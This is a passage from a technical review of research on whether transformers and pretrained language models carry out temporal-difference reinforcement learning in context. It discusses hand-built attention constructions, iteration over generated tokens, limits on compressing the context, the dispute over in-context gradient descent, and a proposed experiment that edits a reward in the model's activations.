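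The form of attention is the difference between the theoretical constructions and large pretrained models that is closest to being resolved, at least for estimating values. The constructions still omit other parts of a language model, such as the feedforward networks between attention layers and the many heads that serve other purposes.

### Finding the transitions in text

The linear construction receives each transition, including the features of the next state, as one ready-made column. A language model might receive "You went left from apple, reached plum and got 3 points", which is a dozen or more tokens. Before it can compute a TD error, it has to work out which words name states, bring the two names and the number together at one position, and recognise "apple" as the same state 20 lines later. It also needs a discount factor, which the linear construction supplies but prompts rarely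 include.

The softmax version relaxes one of these requirements by no longer needing the next state's features to be in the same column. Zhao and colleagues relax another with a network that fits its model from raw records, using fixed masks to set which positions may exchange information. But each record still arrives as a single token with its parts labelled.

The constructions also stop the query from contributing to the update. A language model's causal mask does this only partly, because it prevents earlier positions from attending to the question at the end but lets the final position attend to itself. Under softmax, any weight the final position gives itself reduces the weight on the evidence.

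Llama can evidently extract rewards and transitions from text, since it learned the two-step task from a written record. Nobody has traced where in the network it assembles them. Researchers have used a probe to do this for the transformer that finds paths through trees, and the same kind of probe could show where complete transitions appear in a language model. If complete transitions became readable only in block 30, fewer than 50 of Llama's 80 blocks would be left for TD updates.

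### Depth and generated tokens

In-context TD carries a reward back one step per layer, but Zhao and colleagues show that this limit comes from the particular construction. If the network only has to output the final estimate, the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the number of updates. Each layer can double the look-ahead, as the maze network may have done with its tags, so 32 steps need roughly five rounds of doubling. Such a network never computes most of the intermediate TD estimates, so a researcher looking for one update per layer would not find them.

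The other way around the limit is to iterate over generated tokens. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) uses a single layer of linear attention that works much like the SARSA block of Liang and Lai. The last column of the prompt holds the current value weights $w$, which start at zero. The match scores between this column and the transitions are the TD errors. The network outputs a new column with the updated $w$, appends it to the prompt and runs again, so $k$ generated columns amount to $k$ batch TD updates. In the example with X and Y, successive columns would contain the same estimates as successive layers of the earlier network.

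The guarantee holds with high probability for a small enough learning rate and a record that is long compared with the number of features $d$:

$$\mathcal{L}(w_k) \le C\left[\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha\mu}{2}\right)^{k}\mathcal{L}(w_0) + \varepsilon^2\right].$$

The error $\mathcal{L}$ is zero at the values TD would converge to with unlimited data and these features, and $C$ and $\mu$ are constants that depend on the task. The first term shrinks geometrically with the number of generated columns. If $\alpha\mu/2$ is 0.1, 22 columns remove 90% of it. The second term, $\varepsilon^2$, is roughly proportional to $d/n$, so only more experience reduces it, and doubling the number of transitions roughly halves it.

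Xie and colleagues trained such a layer on 5,000 random versions of Boyan's chain with 16 generated columns each, leaving every weight free to change. The blocks that the construction requires grew, and the others stayed small. Their proof about training covers a narrower case, in which most of the weights are fixed in advance and all the records come from the same process. It shows that the TD weights reach the minimum of the loss as the number of columns goes to infinity.

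The "chain of thought" here is less like a reasoning model's than the name suggests. Each generated column is a vector of exact numbers, while a language model picks one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary and would have to write rounded estimates over several tokens. Researchers could compare written estimates directly with batch TD, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a language model to write them, and a model that reasons in text could just as easily write out a plan.

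### What a compressed record loses

Generated columns make the context longer. For the same record of 2,000 transitions, Zhao and colleagues count 579 kilobytes, compared with 383 for the layered version. They then ask how much of the record a network could discard and still reproduce TD.

After $L$ updates with per-state averaging, the estimate is the sum of the terms $\hat r,\ \gamma\hat P\hat r,\ (\gamma\hat P)^2\hat r$ and so on, where $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the average rewards and transition frequencies in the record. If a fixed linear map turns the compressed tokens into values, the smallest number of tokens that reproduces all $L$ estimates exactly is the number of linearly independent terms, called the Krylov dimension. If every state has the same reward, all the terms are multiples of one another and one token is enough. One of the test problems, with 24 states arranged in 12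 blocks, needs 12 tokens.

With only $m$ tokens, fewer than the exact number, the best possible error on the hardest tasks is proportional to

$$\gamma^m\max\left\{1,\ \frac{1}{m(1-\gamma)}\right\},$$

measured relative to the size of the average rewards. The proof fixes the constant of proportionality only to between 1/64 and about 7.4, so the formula gives the rate at which accuracy improves, not its exact level. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expression is 9.0 for 10 tokens, 4.1 for 20, 0.37 for 100 and 0.13 for 200. Up to about 100 tokens, then, doubling the budget roughly halves the error. Beyond that, each extra token removes 1% of what is left. A simple scheme achieves this rate by storing the estimates at selected depths and reusing the latest stored one in between.

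Many tasks are much easier than the hardest ones. In a task where a simulated car has to climb a hill, a record of 320,000 transitions took 21,250 kilobytes, and a compressed context of 117 kilobytes kept the error to about 0.01. However, the network needed 9,226 kilobytes during compression. On Boyan's chain, with four features, the compressed context was larger than the table of statistics that least-squares TD would store.

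The compressing network has hand-written weights. When Zhao and colleagues trained ordinary softmax transformers to compress the same information, the error soon levelled off as they allowed more tokens. It stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 from 4 to 24 tokens for one design, and between 0.50 and 0.54 from 8 to 24 tokens for another. The hand-written versions reached 0.10 and 0.03 at 24 tokens. The theorem also covers only the values of a fixed policy under the rewards seen so far. If the rewards changed, the stored directions would in general no longer be enough, and the network would need the transitions it had discarded. An agent that summarises its history when its context window fills up could lose transitions it later needs in the same way, although the proof describes nothing like a summary in words.

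### Training on text

The proofs about training assume conditions that pretraining on text doesn't meet. Wang and colleagues' one-layer theorem assumes that the state features are random and independent of the task, and that their distribution stays the same when their entries are reordered or their signs are flipped. State names in text violate the independence assumption whenever they hint at rewards, as "treasure room" does. The proof in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the number of layers goes to infinity. The proofs by Liang and Lai and by Mo and colleagues assume that the model is trained to match the textbook update and starts close to the solution.

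A result from Zhao and colleagues explains why the training signal matters. If a network learns only from the value estimates it reaches after its updates have settled, training can't determine its learning rate, because rates of 0.5 and 1 lead to the same settled values. In their experiment, a network trained on its output after 30 updates came within 0.04 of TD's final estimates on new tasks, but its intermediate estimates were off by up to 0.63. Training on every intermediate estimate closely recovered the intended weights. The three-layer networks of Wang and colleagues did recover the TD weights from outputs alone, probably because the estimates are still far from settled after three updates, so they still depend on the learning rate.

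Next-token prediction supervises only a model's outputs, which are seldom values. A model might learn to estimate values because this helps it predict a player's next move in a written game, but no theorem shows that this training would produce any particular update rule.

### The dispute over gradient descent

Researchers have had a similar debate about learning from worked examples, where the prompt lists inputs with their correct answers. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) reports that small attention-only transformers trained on regression tasks learn models by gradient descent in the forward pass. In some cases the trained weights matched weights constructed by hand to implement gradient descent, and the networks also improved on plain gradient descent by correcting for the problem's curvature. Other researchers then extended the idea to pretrained language models.

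Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that extending the linear-attention results to large pretrained models confuses two claims. One is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The other is that the weights learned by pretraining on natural text make the two equivalent on any task. The constructions and the regression experiments support only the first claim.

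Several of these objections apply to in-context TD with little change. The regression networks were trained on the same kind of task they were later tested on. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, the hand-written key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the model's real matrices are far denser. The construction also needs a factor of one over the number of examples, and it doesn't explain how fixed weights would adjust to a longer prompt. The linear TD network has this factor built into each layer. Softmax attention avoids the problem because its weights always sum to one.

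Shen and colleagues' main argument is that gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models give different answers when the examples are reordered. They confirmed this on LLaMA-7B with eight examples in ten orders. The model was also more sensitive to order than two variants of gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. Batch TD in the linear construction doesn't depend on the order of the transitions either, so a model whose value estimates change when complete transitions are reordered isn't running it exactly, though, as with the Bayesian tests, the size of the change matters more than whether there is one.

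Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, either the whole model or one matrix in one layer, on the same one to eight examples it was given in the prompt. The ten most probable next words overlapped less between fine-tuning and in-context learning than between two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. This is weaker evidence than the order test because fine-tuning for 200 passes over a handful of examples overfits badly. Fine-tuned accuracy on a news classification task was 42% with 8 examples and 69% with 512. The constructions describe a very different process, in which a small model hidden inside the network gets a few updates. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all the parts of LLaMA where such a model might be, and that the universal claim they tested may be too strong.

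The most developed defence of the weight-update view since then comes from Google Research. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the fact that each transformer block passes the output of attention to a feedforward network, whose first step multiplies it by a matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output without the context and $a'$ the output with it. The change

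$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

makes the block without the context produce exactly what the original block produces with it. If $W$ is the identity, $a$ is $(1,0)$ and $a'$ is $(1,2)$, then $\Delta W$ has a 2 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying $(1,0)$ by the changed matrix gives $(1,2)$, as required. Among all the matrices that do this, it is the smallest change.

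The identity is correct and applies to real transformer blocks. But it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it can't show that a model has learned a learning algorithm. The matrix also changes with every token. Dherin and colleagues describe the updates as a form of gradient descent, but add that this is largely algebra, because any sequence of changes to a matrix is gradient descent on some sequence of linear losses. They obtain an ordinary least-squares loss only for linear attention with specially chosen weights. For softmax they rely on in-context regression experiments, in which the implicit updates tracked those of fine-tuning.

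Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to every position in the sequence, to later blocks and to layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real models use. They tested the extension on small regression tasks and left large models for later work. None of this helps choose among the accounts of in-context reinforcement learning, because a network that averaged returns and one that planned would both satisfy the same identity.

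### Scores in the prompt of real models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, bring the question closer to reward. They sample eight outputs from a model for the same input, score each one, and show the model the outputs with their scores before asking for a better one. In theory, attention can add up the outputs in proportion to their scores:

$$h_{\text{out}} = h + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,y_i.$$

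Here $h$ is the activation vector at the query, $y_i$ the vector for output $i$, $r_i$ its score, and $\eta$ a step size. If the average score is subtracted from each $r_i$ and the output layer is the identity, this is exactly the update of REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient method, applied to $h$ instead of the weights.

Experiments on five open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families covered reading comprehension and school mathematics. Outputs with higher scores gained more probability, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.74. With shuffled scores, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.03. These near-zero correlations must be with the original scores for the control to show that the models used the displayed scores, because a model that did so should still favour outputs with high shuffled scores. The prompt also lists the examples from worst to best, so position could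 explain part of the main effect.

Attention to an output also rose with its score, and the change in probability per output fell roughly in proportion to one over the number of examples. The formula predicts this decline, but any softmax lookup that spreads a fixed total weight over more examples would also produce it. Each output receives its own score immediately, so the task is a bandit problem with text as the actions. Because there is no later state to bootstrap from, the result is compatible with TD, with averaging and with imitation of the better examples.

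### Where each assumption stands

| Assumption in the proofs | Status | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Softmax constructions exist for value estimation | Whether a pretrained model separates states sharply enough, and whether it has anything like the shift |
| Attention in both directions | Open | A construction that works under a causal mask |
| One aligned column per transition | Partly relaxed by Zhao and colleagues' raw records | The positions and layers where a model assembles transitions from text |
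| One update per layer | Relaxed by generated columns and by doubling | Running value estimates in a model's activations or written reasoning |
| Whole record stays available | Compression works with hand-written weights | A trained network that compresses as well |
| Fixed policy | Constructions exist for SARSA, actor-critic and soft Q-learning | The same updates in a network that never had them as a training target |
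| Training on random reward tasks | Open for text | Any link between next-token prediction and a TD update |

Editing a single reward in the model's activations would be the most useful test of whether the claim extends to a pretrained model. Researchers should use a base model with public weights, before any fine-tuning on rewards. The prompt would describe steps among places with invented names, including several steps from X to Y and several from Y onward, with new transitions and rewards for every run. Researchers could find the positions and layers that carry a reward by swapping activations between prompts that differ only in that reward. They would then edit those activations to raise the reward on one step out of Y by 0.5, and track the estimates for X and Y through the remaining layers.

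The softmax construction predicts the results from the model's attention weights, with almost no fitted parameters. If Y gives the edited step a weight of 0.25 and the learning rate is 1, the estimate for Y should rise by 0.125. If X always leads to Y and the discount factor is 0.9, the estimate for X should rise by about 0.11 one update later. Averaging past returns does not predict this delay, because the returns from both states already include the reward. A planner that passes values back one step at a time would show the same delay, so the researchers would also need to check whether TD errors change at the individual steps from X to Y.

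The test needs the control edit to an unconnected place and also the original edit in a copy of the model with random weights. That copy satisfies the algebraic identity of Dherin and colleagues but should show no such pattern. Repeating the test on checkpoints saved during pretraining would show whether the mechanism forms then or only during later training on rewards. Because the causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, the record should appear twice, with the edit in the first occurrence and the measurements in the second.
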